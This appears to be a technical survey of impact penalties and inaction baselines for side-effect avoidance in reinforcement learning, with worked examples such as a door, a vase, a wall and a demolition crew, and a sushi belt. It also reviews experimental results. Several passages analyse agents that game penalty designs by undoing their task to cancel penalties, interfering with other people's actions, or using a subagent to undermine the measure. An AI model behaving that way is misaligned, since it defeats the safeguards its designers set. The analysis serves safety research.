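The stepwise baseline penalizes the car for the collision before it happens, whether or not it happens, so braking doesn't reduce the penalty. If the measure also counts improvements, it penalizes the car again for braking, because the pedestrian's survival departs from the default.

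No penalty weight makes the car drive and stop at the light. If the trip is worth more to the car than the penalty for setting off, it drives and runs the light, and if the trip is worth less, it stays parked. The initial-inaction baseline, by contrast, compares the outcome with one in which the car never set off and the pedestrian got across, so the car has a reason to brake.

Lindner and colleagues criticise the assumption that the agent will do nothing after its next action. An agent that considers jumping, for example, can't include its landing in the rollout. They suggest that rollouts should follow some other policy, such as the one the agent is currently using. An agent that planned to close the door would then receive no penalty for opening it.

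That would require a more complete world model. To predict inaction, the agent only needs to know what the no-op does in each state, but to predict its own behaviour it must know the results of all the actions it might take. The suggestion also works only if the agent keeps to its plan. Once outside, it still gains nothing by closing the door, so an agent that reconsidered at every step would leave the door open. If its model predicted this correctly, the agent would receive the penalty for the vase when it opened the door, as before.

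### Wanted and unwanted offsetting

Closing the door is a form of offsetting, just like putting the rescued vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline rules out both because the penalty is never negative and is always zero for a no-op. Whatever the agent has done so far, it can avoid all future penalties by doing nothing from now on, so undoing an earlier action can't reduce its penalty any further.

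The initial-inaction baseline rewards both kinds of offsetting because each restores the outcome that would have occurred if the agent had done nothing from the start. Closing the door keeps the vase intact, and putting the rescued vase back causes it to break.

So designers face a trade-off. If the agent receives a permanent penalty when it causes a delayed effect, it has no reason to prevent that effect later. If preventing the effect cancels the penalty, the agent can also cancel penalties by undoing its task, because neither baseline contains any information about which effects the designers asked for.

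Krakovna and colleagues propose a fix that combines the initial inaction baseline with a reward that continues for as long as the task stays done. This works well in the door example. The agent closes the door to save the vase, and it still goes to the store because it earns its reward there.

Restarting the inaction baseline after each reward would also work here, as long as the agent gets no reward until it reaches the store. But designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning. If the agent got one for leaving the house, the baseline would restart with the door open and the wind blowing, so it would again include the broken vase. This version also needs rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode. Otherwise the agent could reach the store before the vase fell and never be penalized for breaking it.

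Lindner and colleagues, who object to the continuing reward, propose separating the two kinds of offsetting with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. Everything downstream of the goal would count as a consequence of the task. The agent would have no incentive to undo those consequences but could offset anything else. The vase is safe because the agent completed the rescue, so it would stay safe. The door was open before the agent reached the store, so the agent could close it. Someone would have to supply the graph, or the agent would have to learn it, and Lindner and colleagues don't know how to extend the proposal to tasks without a distinct goal state. The agent would also have no incentive to undo any harm downstream of the goal.

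The initial-inaction baseline is also less convenient for training than the stepwise one. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, but with this baseline the penalty also depends on how many steps have passed since the start. The stepwise baseline avoids this problem because the agent can compute it from the previous state alone. To avoid it with initial inaction, designers could pick a random state from the initial rollout and use it as a fixed baseline. They could also compute a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's whole policy with a rollout of inaction, but this again requires a complete model.

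### When doing nothing means a crash

The stepwise baseline has a different problem when the agent has to keep acting to prevent a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of driving a car on a winding road, where a no-op at any point would lead to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car while steering, it receives no penalty, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash.

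The result can be worse than indifference. Suppose the measure assigns 10 points to the car and 1 to the coffee, and the trip takes 100 steps.

| | Penalty per step, decreases only | Penalty per step, all differences |
|---|---|---|
| Steers and keeps the coffee in the cup | 0 | 11 |
| Steers after spilling the coffee | 0 | 10 |

If only decreases count, the agent isn't penalized for ruining anything that a crash would have ruined. If all differences count, it is penalized for avoiding the crash at every bend, and the penalty is larger while the coffee is still in the cup. Over the whole trip, the penalty is 1,100 points for a careful driver and 1,000 for one that tips out the coffee at the start. Penalizing each effect only once doesn't help, because every bend brings a new crash to avoid.

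The initial-inaction baseline does better if the car is parked when the trip begins, since the coffee would then have stayed in the cup. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving, and then inaction from the start also ends in a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a default such as following the road, though they expect that a default that works for every task will be hard to define.

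The stepwise baseline has another weakness if the agent can build a subagent, a second machine that acts for it. The forum post *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that a subagent completely undermines every impact measure that uses this baseline.

### Larger worlds

Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a much harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). The test builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent moves around the grid creating or destroying cells, and a careless move can set off changes that spread for many steps. Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds like this one.

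Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to four SafeLife tasks. The agent earned rewards for building grey patterns or removing red ones, and the side effect was damage to green patterns, which the reward ignored. The worlds had billions of states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds, so learning many random goals was impractical. Instead, the researchers trained a small neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which they used as the reward for one auxiliary goal. They then trained another network to learn the Q-values for this goal and froze it before training the agent on the task with the penalty.

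The agent compared each action with a single no-op, without rollouts. The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of the episode with what they would have been if the world had evolved undisturbed from the start. They therefore trained the agent with a stepwise baseline but graded it with something close to the initial-inaction baseline.

They also trained an agent with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports the results. Percentages in the table are relative to an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

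| Task | AUP side effects | AUP reward | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | slightly higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | similar | far fewer side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

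The starting-state penalty did well on side effects in the first three tasks, where little changes unless the agent changes it. In the fourth, new yellow cells kept appearing by themselves, and the agent wandered erratically without completing its task. One would expect this from a starting-state baseline in a changing world. But the results don't isolate the effect of the baseline, because one penalty counted cells and the other measured attainable utility.

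With AUP, the agent earned more reward than the unpenalised one in two of the four tasks, perhaps because the penalty happened to guide its learning. Wainwright and Eckersley had also speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the task. The main tests gradually raised the penalty weight, λ, to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

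These experiments show that a one-step comparison can prevent a good deal of damage in a world where effects spread over time. They didn't test a version with rollouts, so they don't show how much of the remaining damage was delayed. They also didn't include a task like the door example, in which the agent has to go back and undo something.

### Deriving a penalty from a delayed goal

Turner also tried to derive a side-effect penalty from a more basic problem. Suppose the agent doesn't know what its designers really want, but at each step there is a probability p that they will tell it. Until then, it should earn what reward it can while staying able to pursue whatever goal they eventually give it. Turner proved that the best policy for this problem maximises

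R̄(sᵢ) − p/(1 − p) · E[V(sᵢ⁽⁰⁾) − V(sᵢ)]

where R̄ is the average of the rewards the designers might have in mind, V is the most the agent could earn from a state once it knows the goal, and sᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the initial-inaction baseline at step i. The penalty weight is now the odds that the designers reveal the goal at any given step. If the probability is 10%, the weight is 1/9.

To see whether AUP suits this problem, Turner tested it in two of the earlier gridworlds, with the agent learning its real goal at step 10. In the crate world, the AUP agent outscored an agent without a penalty on 780 of 1,000 randomly generated goals. In the world with the person, it did so on only 493, about as often as chance, and Turner wasn't sure why the results differed.

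The baseline has no effect on what the agent does, because the agent can't change V(sᵢ⁽⁰⁾) and subtracting it lowers every policy's score by the same amount. The formula therefore acts as a bonus for keeping options open, even though it looks like an impact penalty. This gives the agent a reason to push the sushi off the belt before the customer eats it, which is the behaviour that inaction baselines were supposed to prevent.

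The baseline matters only when the penalty ignores increases, as relative reachability does, or treats them like decreases, as AUP does. Turner's formula gives no reason for a penalty to do either, and the thesis concedes that the choice of baseline and deviation measure "remains more of an art than a science".

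## How learning moves the predicted baseline

In most experiments so far, the agent could predict exactly what would happen if it did nothing. An agent that still has to learn this will sometimes revise its prediction, which moves the baseline. Its penalty can therefore change either because it acted or because it learned something.

To separate the two, take a penalty that concerns a single event, such as a wall coming down. Let pₙ(a) be the probability that the wall ends up gone if the agent takes action a, according to its world model after n revisions. The penalty for a is

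β · |pₙ(a) − b|

where b is the baseline probability. Choosing a different action changes a, and learning changes n. The designers can set b in three ways:

- With an updated baseline, b = pₙ(∅). The agent recomputes it with its current model each time it learns something.
- With a frozen baseline, b = p₀(∅). The agent predicts it once, with its first model, and never revises it.
- With the starting-state baseline, b = 0 if the wall is standing when the agent begins.

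Doing nothing never incurs a penalty when the baseline is updated, because the agent is comparing two identical predictions. With a frozen baseline, the penalty for doing nothing is β · |pₙ(∅) − p₀(∅)|, or β times the distance the agent's prediction has moved since the start. The agent can reduce this penalty only by acting to make the old prediction come true.

### The wall and the demolition crew

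Suppose an agent has to get to the far side of a wall. Knocking the wall down would save it time worth 0.5, while going around would leave it standing. A demolition crew may come and remove the wall. The agent can stop the crew, but doing so would lower its reward by 0.15. The penalty weight β is 1. The agent makes only one decision, so the initial-inaction and stepwise-inaction baselines are the same.

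At first the agent thinks the crew will come with probability 0.1, so the baseline probability that the wall will be gone is also 0.1. If the agent knocks the wall down, the wall is certainly gone, so the penalty is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and the payoff is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. If it goes around, the probability stays at 0.1 and the payoff is 0. If it stops the crew, the probability falls to 0, so the penalty is 0.1 and the payoff is −0.15 − 0.1 = −0.25. The agent goes around because that has the highest payoff.

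Then it reads a work order and revises the probability to 0.9. The best payoff in each row is in bold.

| | Knock down the wall | Go around | Stop the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning, inaction baseline | −0.4 | **0** | −0.25 |
| After learning, updated baseline | **0.4** | 0 | −1.05 |
| After learning, baseline frozen at 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 | **−0.25** |
| After learning, starting-state baseline | −0.5 | −0.9 | **−0.15** |

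Updating the baseline lets the agent demolish the wall. The penalty for doing so drops from 0.9 to 0.1, although the wall, the reward and the action are unchanged. This doesn't settle whether the crew's plans excuse the agent. Freezing the baseline avoids the drop in the penalty but makes the agent stop the crew, just as the starting-state baseline does. In both cases the agent expects a change that its baseline doesn't include, so it gains by preventing the change.

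Freezing the baseline at a low probability delays this interference but doesn't prevent it. The agent starts to interfere when its probability that the crew will come reaches 0.15 with the starting-state baseline and 0.35 with the frozen one. With the updated baseline, it starts knocking the wall down at 0.5.

Changing the penalty weight doesn't fix the frozen baseline either. After the agent has read the work order, it knocks the wall down if β is below about 0.81 and stops the crew if β is higher. No value makes it go around. The updated baseline is safe if β is above 5, because the agent then goes around. But the designers would have to know this in advance, because before the agent reads the work order, any weight above about 0.56 protects the wall. Counting only damage to the wall doesn't help, since it lowers the penalty for stopping the crew but not the penalty for demolition.

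Now suppose the agent's first belief was the mistaken one. It starts with a 0.9 probability that the crew will come, then learns that the probability is 0.1. If the baseline stays frozen at 0.9, knocking down the wall scores 0.4 and going around scores −0.8. Even if demolition saved no time, it would score −0.1 and still be the better choice. The agent would destroy a wall that was probably going to stay up, because its baseline contains a prediction it no longer believes. With an updated baseline, it would go around. The main argument for updating is that it lets the agent correct such mistakes.

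The frozen baseline fails because it compares a new prediction with an old one. The designers could instead freeze the whole model that the penalty uses, so that both predictions stay the same. The payoffs would then remain at −0.4, 0 and −0.25, and the agent would keep going around. The frozen Q-value network that Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife comes close to this. But such a penalty leaves out every danger the agent discovers later. If the agent finds out that a lever it pulls every day is also draining a pond, the frozen model still predicts a full pond, and the agent receives no penalty for draining it.

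### When the agent learns after it has acted

The two inaction baselines differ once the agent has acted. Suppose the agent knocks the wall down while it still thinks the crew is unlikely to come, then reads the work order. With the stepwise baseline, it receives a single penalty of 0.9, which reading the order does not reduce. With an updated initial-inaction baseline, it receives a penalty at every step, which is 0.9 until it reads the order and 0.1 from then on.

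If the beliefs come in the opposite order, the initial-inaction penalty jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 per step when the agent discovers that the crew was never likely to come. The agent then has a reason to rebuild the wall, which it would not have under the stepwise baseline because that baseline never rewards offsetting. This is an advantage of the initial-inaction baseline, since an agent that is still learning will sometimes recognise harm only after causing it.

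An agent's penalty can fall because the agent found a gentler way to do its job or because it revised its prediction of what would have happened if it had done nothing. People monitoring the agent therefore can't conclude much from the drop alone. To tell which happened, they can compute the penalty for the same action with both the old and new world models, since any difference comes from learning.

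Penalties that compare values instead of states can also change when the agent's value estimates improve, even if its predictions of the states stay the same. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, for example, the agent estimates the value of states in imagined situations, and the penalty averages the losses across several of these estimates.

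### A baseline learned by doing nothing

Krakovna and colleagues tested a learned baseline in their 2020 paper, as part of what they call the future-task approach. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase. The agent therefore earns a bonus for still being able to complete future tasks:

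bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^N(i, s)

Each future task i is to reach a particular goal state. F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, which the researchers set equal for all states. N(i, s) is the number of steps the agent would need to reach task i's goal from state s. The discount factor γ makes distant goals worth less. D(s) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise.

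This bonus causes interference when used alone, so Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start and then attempts the same future task. The real agent earns the bonus only once both agents have reached the goal, so the exponent becomes the larger of their two step counts.

Suppose a future task requires the sushi, which the agent could fetch in four steps if it took the dish off the belt now. Under the original bonus with γ = 0.99, this option is worth 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. In the reference agent's world, the customer has eaten the sushi, so the reference agent never reaches the goal and the option is worth 0 whatever the real agent does. If the task instead requires a vase that only the real agent could have broken, the reference agent can reach the goal in four steps. The real agent then earns 0.96 if it left the vase intact and 0 if it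 broke it. In deterministic worlds, the bonus with a reference agent creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the initial-inaction baseline.

The learning agent used its own experience to predict where the reference agent would be. If it had tried the no-op in a state, it used the outcome it had seen; otherwise, it assumed that the state would stay the same. Before any training, the predicted baseline is therefore the starting state, and the agent has the same reasons to interfere as it would with a starting-state baseline.

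The prediction then improves one state at a time. The agent has to try the no-op with the dish at the beginning of the belt, then one square further along, and so on. If it has tried only the first two positions, the dish in its baseline moves two squares and then stays there. The agent may have seen the belt move whenever it walked, but it stores the outcome of each action separately. Until it has tried standing still, its model predicts that the belt moves only when the agent walks.

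The agent has five actions: four directions and the no-op. If it chose among them at random, it would start with five no-ops in a row in about one of every 3,000 episodes, though it could also reach the same states by stepping away and back. Training in the sushi world lasted 50,000 episodes, so the agent had many chances to reach those states.

The researchers counted how often the agent interfered with the sushi per episode, and how many side effects it caused in four other gridworlds. One is the box world from the 2018 experiments, and another has a vase on the shortest path to the goal. In the remaining two, the agent collects coins and can push boxes into places they can't leave. The exact version of the method calculates the value of every future task, while the approximate version estimates these values with a small neural network.

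| Bonus | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the starting state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, approximate, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, approximate, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

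The exact version ran out of memory in the world with three coins.

Adding the baseline stopped the interference in the exact version and cut the average from 0.64 to 0.05 in the approximate version. It made no difference in the other four worlds, where only the agent changes anything, so the assumption that the state stays the same is correct from the beginning. Krakovna and colleagues report that the learned baseline gave similar results to one computed with a perfect model of the no-op.

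This is good evidence that an agent can learn an adequate inaction baseline in a small world. It is weaker evidence about what happens during learning, because the figures come from the last 1,000 episodes, when the agent had finished exploring. They don't show how often it pushed the dish off the belt while its baseline was still wrong. The two versions differ in how they calculate the value of future tasks, not in how they predict inaction, so the remaining 0.05 doesn't measure errors in the baseline.

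### Learning the no-op in larger worlds

An agent in a gridworld can try the no-op in every state that matters, but an agent in a building full of people never meets exactly the same state twice, so its world model has to generalise from earlier occasions. Recent research describes several ways this generalisation can fail, some of which raise the penalty while others lower it.

Some world models that generate video of what the agent would see can reintroduce the assumption that nothing changes. According to *Code Plans, Diffusion Renders* (2026), when an object leaves the camera's view in such a model, its internal state may effectively stop evolving until it comes back into view. Suppose a robot leaves a full pot of soup on the stove and works in another room for an hour. Its baseline still contains a full pot. If someone eats the soup in the meantime and the robot compares the real kitchen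 with its baseline when it returns, it receives a penalty for the missing soup.

The robot could avoid this by comparing two predictions from the same model, one for its action and one for the no-op, because the pot would be full in both. But if the robot had turned up the heat before it left, neither prediction would include the burnt soup, and the robot would receive no penalty for a real side effect.

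A model can also make the opposite mistake and predict that the agent's actions change very little. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (2026) describes models that rely on "visual inertia", the tendency of one video frame to resemble the last. They can predict recorded data well even though their predictions change little when the action changes. Suppose such a model puts the probability that the wall ends up gone at 0.1 if the agent does nothing and 0.15 if it knocks the wall down. The penalty is then 0.05 instead of 0.9, and the net reward for demolition is 0.45. The penalty is low because the model underestimates the effect of the agent's actions, and it rises as the agent learns what they do.

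The agent may also learn the wrong effects of inaction from its data. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) points out that a model of what usually follows an action isn't necessarily a model of what the action causes. Learning what it causes requires enough examples of the action and a sound argument that the data reveal its effect. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) sets out when a robot can learn an action's effects from recorded behaviour. The main condition is that the record includes everything that influenced the choice of action and could also influence the outcome.

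No-ops can easily violate this condition, because agents tend to be idle at particular times. Suppose a robot has been idle on 95 nights, while it was charging, and on 5 working days. Demolition crews remove a wall on 90% of working days and never at night. If the robot's records don't include the time, it will estimate a 4.5% chance that a wall disappears when it does nothing, and it will use this figure as its baseline even in the middle of a working day. The remedies Yang and colleagues list include randomised exploration, which here would mean taking no-ops at random hours, and recording the missing information, which here would be the time.

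### Models that learn what actions change

An agent can work out the difference between acting and doing nothing by predicting both futures in full and subtracting, or it can try to learn the difference directly. An older forum post, *Learning Impact in RL*, had already proposed separating an agent's impact from the "passive dynamics" of its environment. When a reader compared this to Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty, the post's author replied that the proposal was only about learning a model of impact, which designers could then use in a penalty. Several groups built models of this kind in 2026, mostly to help agents plan better.

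The closest match to an inaction baseline comes from Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DWM*. Their models work with a latent state zₜ, a compressed representation of what the agent sees, and they divide each change in it into two parts:

world effect = E[zₜ₊₁ | history, ∅] − zₜ

action effect = (zₜ₊₁ − zₜ) − world effect

The world effect is the change the model should predict if the agent takes the no-op now. The action effect is the rest of the change, which equals the difference between the state that occurred and the stepwise-inaction baseline.

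Zhang and colleagues first showed that ordinary models work poorly in worlds where things move on their own. They took three simulated tasks and added a constant source of motion to each, such as gravity that keeps a block sliding while the agent tries to push it into position. Then they measured how often an agent planning with such a model reached its goal.

| Task | No added motion, ordinary model | Added motion, ordinary model | Added motion, DWM |
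|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into position | 94% | 32% | 44% |
| Move an arm into position | 82% | 60% | 70.7% |
| Reach a target in two rooms | 94% | 60% | 76.7% |

To give the ordinary model more examples of inaction, the researchers retrained it for the block task on data in which 30% of the frames had no action, but success stayed about the same, at 30%. They concluded that the fault lay in the training objective, which treats each change as a whole. DWM adds a second output during training that has to stay the same when the action changes but differ from one situation to the next. This output therefore tends to capture what happens regardless of the action.

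The result suggests that standing still more often, which gave the gridworld agent a good baseline, may not be enough for an agent with a neural world model. The evidence is indirect, because the 30% figure measures planning, not the accuracy of the model's no-op predictions. DWM also recovers only part of the lost performance, and some of the loss may reflect a harder task.

DWM's way of learning the world effect also doesn't match the definition, because training never compares the second output with what really happened after a no-op. The researchers checked that this output barely responds to the action, and its variation across actions was about 1% or less of the main prediction's. An output could pass this test and still be wrong about inaction. Designers who want a baseline might do better to give the no-op to the main predictor, whose one-step error in the block task fell from 0.372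 to 0.038. Over 20 steps the error grew to 0.344, about nine times as large, which is a concern for long inaction rollouts.

Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, go further and discard the shared part of the future altogether. If F(s, a) is the predicted future after action a, with later steps counting for less, their model learns only

κ(s, a) = F(s, a) − Σ_b ρ(b) F(s, b)

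where the second term is an average over a set of reference actions b with weights ρ(b). Anything that happens whichever action the agent takes appears in both terms and cancels. The average itself would be a poor baseline. In the wall example, with equal weights on the three actions and a crew that comes with probability 0.1, the average probability of losing the wall is 0.37, so an agent that did nothing would pay 0.27. But the model preserves the difference between any two actions, so designers can use κ(s, a) − κ(s, ∅) instead. For a goal that scores the future with weights w, this gives

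Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) = w · [κ(s, a) − κ(s, ∅)]

which is the comparison that attainable utility preservation makes for each auxiliary goal. One difference is that Chen and colleagues assume the agent follows a fixed policy after its first action, whereas attainable utility assumes that it pursues the auxiliary goal as well as possible. If the fixed policy were to do nothing, the model would be learning the difference between two inaction rollouts.

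The tests used four simulated bodies and added 64 randomly drifting signals that the agent couldn't influence, mixed into everything it observed. For randomly drawn goals it hadn't seen in training, the model had to pick the best of three or five first actions, including applying no force. In the table, a model that predicted the same effect for every action would have an effect error of 1.

| Body | Chance | Right action, quotient model | Right action, ordinary model | Effect error, quotient model | Effect error, ordinary model |
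|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 33% | 99.98% | 25% | 0.000007 | 1.22 |
| Reacher | 20% | 96% | 26% | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Cheetah | 20% | 64% | 27% | 0.45 | 1.02 |
| Walker | 20% | 31% | 30% | 1.05 | 1.65 |

The ordinary model's estimates of what actions change were worse than useless for all four bodies, so an impact penalty computed from them would have been mostly noise. The quotient model's estimates were far better for the first two bodies but no better than useless for the last, the walker, which has more joints and is often in contact with the ground. The added signals were deliberately large, so the quotient model's advantage may be smaller in ordinary settings.

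The training data are a bigger obstacle. Chen and colleagues copied each simulated situation and ran every action from it with the same random events. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) explains that if hidden background factors differ between two predicted futures, comparing them no longer isolates the effect of the decision. A robot in a real building can't collect data this way because it can't copy the building. Chen and colleagues describe a way to learn from ordinary experience but haven't tested it.

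Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train a model to predict how a recorded sequence of events would have differed with another action. For a delivery robot on a busy street, the model would take the street as recorded and remove the parcel that the robot put down, which should be easier than predicting the whole street from scratch. They prove that if the environment is complex enough compared with the effects of actions, a model trained on N pairs of futures can reach an accuracy that no ordinary model trained on 2N single transitions is guaranteed to reach.

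Without such pairs, their method uses an ordinary model to infer the random influences behind a recorded event, then reruns the event with a different action. More than one set of random influences can fit the same data. Kim and colleagues can use any of these sets to train a policy, because the average is correct for all of them. An impact penalty adds up the absolute size of each difference, so its total would depend on which set was used.

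The correction in *Counterfactual World Models* adds the predicted difference between two actions' outcomes to the observed outcome. Computing the baseline this way wouldn't make a penalty any less dependent on the model, because the observed outcome would cancel out when the penalty compared it with the baseline, leaving only the predicted difference.

Yang and colleagues propose comparing plans in the same imagined situation, so that errors common to both plans cancel. Their agent switches from its current plan to a new one only if the new plan is unlikely to do worse. This resembles an impact penalty that uses the current plan as the baseline instead of inaction. But "worse" is measured by the task reward, so breaking a vase wouldn't count against a plan if it didn't affect the reward. They present the theory and a plan for experiments but no results.

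All of these models could make the comparison with inaction more accurate, and they work best when the agent's effect doesn't depend on what else is happening in the world. In the block task, Zhang and colleagues found that the predicted effects of pushing hardly changed under directions of gravity that weren't in the model's training data. An agent that learned it was on a different slope would revise its baseline, but its push would make about the same difference.

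The wall is different because both the agent and the crew can knock it down. The agent's demolition makes a difference only if the wall would otherwise have stood, so the difference between demolition and inaction is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the crew comes. When p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, even a perfect model of what actions change will lower its estimate of this difference from 0.9 to 0.1, and demolition becomes worthwhile. A model that learns only such differences also commits designers to an updated baseline, because it contains no prediction of the wall's future that they could freeze or compare with the starting state.

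## Sharper predictions, chance and changing concepts

In the wall example, the penalty changed because the agent learned about the demolition crew. It can also change because the agent gets better at predicting the effects of its own actions. Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that if an AI has trouble predicting an event, it will give the event nearly the same probability whether or not it acts, so the event adds little to the penalty. They see this as an advantage because it helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. But the agent loses this advantage as its predictions improve.

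### Tracing a storm back to a draught

Suppose that 101 small disturbances in the air decide whether a storm hits a distant town, and the storm comes if an odd number of them occur. One of them is the draught a robot makes when it moves. The robot guesses whether each of the other 100 will occur, and each guess has an independent probability ε of being wrong. By moving, the robot always changes whether the storm comes, but it can predict the direction of the change only if it knows about the other disturbances:

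|P(storm | move) − P(storm | ∅)| = (1 − 2ε)¹⁰⁰

The difference is about two in ten billion if 90% of its guesses are right, 0.13 if 99% are right, and 0.82 if 99.9% are right.

Suppose the robot earns 0.5 for going around a wall, 0.65 for knocking the wall down, and nothing for staying put. Nobody else will touch the wall. The penalty is β times the largest change the robot makes to the probability of any one event.

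| Accuracy of each guess | Penalty for going around | Penalty for knocking down | Values of β that make the robot go around |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | almost 0 | β | anything above 0.15, up to about 2 billion |
| 99% | 0.13β | β | 0.17 to 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 0.82β | β | none |

With β above 0.65, the most accurate robot stays put, and with β below 0.65, it knocks the wall down. It never goes around, because the storm makes the penalty for going around almost as large as the penalty for demolition. Adding up the changes instead of taking the largest one would solve the problem for one storm, but if five such storms depended on the robot's movements, no value of β would work.

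Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might start with a very high penalty weight and lower it until the AI does something useful, but the AI could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. In their example, people may report and discuss that the AI did anything at all, which could affect economic policy or the development of later AI. If the AI can predict this, every action has a large impact and no penalty weight is safe.

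Lindner and colleagues call the pressure towards doing nothing an inaction incentive, and expect it to be strongest in agents that can predict the consequences of their actions in detail. The incentive matters most when the world is sensitive to typical actions, such as moving around, because the agent needs these for almost any task. Sensitivity to firing a weapon would matter less, since the agent can usually work without firing one. They advise against weakening the agent's predictions to remove the incentive, because it needs good predictions to avoid side effects.

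Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes the opposite failure, in which every option already has the maximum penalty and so the penalty no longer affects the choice between them. For example, if an AI will disturb the weather whatever it does, the penalty gives it no reason to avoid directing a hurricane. An inaction baseline still gives the no-op a penalty of zero, so the agent has one safe option. But once designers lower β enough for the agent to act, the penalty barely distinguishes ordinary actions from harmful ones.

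### What weather models can trace

A more accurate forecaster doesn't always detect more of its own small effects. In physics-based weather simulations, tiny disturbances can grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, which is known as the butterfly effect. AI weather models now rival these simulations in accuracy, but Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the AI models lack this rapid early growth. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports a similar weakness in four recent models.

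Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the weakness to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They compared versions of the model Pangu-Weather with different time steps. With one-hour steps, small disturbances grew almost as they do in a physics-based simulation, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. With 24-hour steps, the forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, but small disturbances grew slowly. An agent that used the more accurate version would therefore calculate a smaller penalty for opening a window. The pressure towards inaction depends on whether the world model represents the small scales where the agent's effects begin, and training a model to forecast accurately may not make it represent them.

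Every agent is also limited in what it can trace. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that even a small uncertainty about starting conditions makes some chaotic events unpredictable for any intelligence. If there were 1,000 other disturbances instead of 100, the robot that guesses each one with 99.9% accuracy would see a difference of only about 0.14.

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, searched a weather model for small changes to the starting conditions that would turn Hurricane Fiona, which went north to Canada in 2022, towards the east coast of the United States. They found changes that turned it and made it stronger than Hurricane Sandy. None of the 1,000 random changes of similar size that they tried came close to this result. The model was too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, and the changes covered far more of the atmosphere than a robot's draught would.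 Still, the difference between the chosen and random changes shows why designers might want a penalty that treats a random disturbance differently from one that the agent has chosen for its distant effects.

### The visitor and the vase

Chance causes problems even without chaos. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent doing nothing in a room when a person walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks over a vase. The designers don't want the agent to interfere in those cases, or to break the vase itself in the other 90%.

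Suppose the baseline averages over what the visitor might do, giving a 0.1 probability that the vase is broken. The penalty is then the distance between 0.1 and the actual outcome, which counts as 1 if the vase is broken and 0 if it is whole. Alternatively, the baseline could use the same random outcomes for the visitor in the comparison world as in the real one.

| Baseline | Penalty if the vase ends up whole | Penalty if it ends up broken |
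|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Fixed, visitor would miss the vase | 0 | 1 |
| Fixed, visitor would hit the vase | 1 | 0 |

With the averaged baseline, an agent that sees the visitor about to hit the vase can reduce its penalty from 0.9 to 0.1 by stopping the visitor. With the fixed baseline, it gets no penalty for letting the accident happen.

The future-task bonus has the same fault if random events are sampled independently in the agent's world and the reference agent's. The agent earns the bonus for a task that requires the vase only if the vase is whole in both worlds. Leaving discounting aside, an agent that does nothing has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of this. By keeping the visitor out, it raises the chance to 90%. If the same random events happened in both worlds, the chance would be 90% either way, and the agent would gain nothing by keeping the visitor out.

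An averaged baseline works better if the agent compares it with another prediction instead of the outcome. Before the visitor arrives, the agent predicts a 10% chance of breakage if it does nothing, which matches the baseline, so the penalty is zero. But the agent could also keep the visitor out and break the vase itself on one day in ten, chosen at random. The predicted chance of breakage would still be 10%, and the penalty would still be zero. Comparing with the fixed baseline would reveal this, because the vase's fate would differ from that baseline on 18% of days.

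Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest refining the definition of interference by applying the original test to each random seed separately, instead of averaging over all seeds. A random seed is a number that determines how every chance event in a simulator turns out. The researchers add that it is unclear how to apply the refined definition outside a simulator.

A real room has no random seed that the agent can reuse, even after the agent learns the probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) studies how much one can still infer from the probabilities about what would have happened in a particular case.

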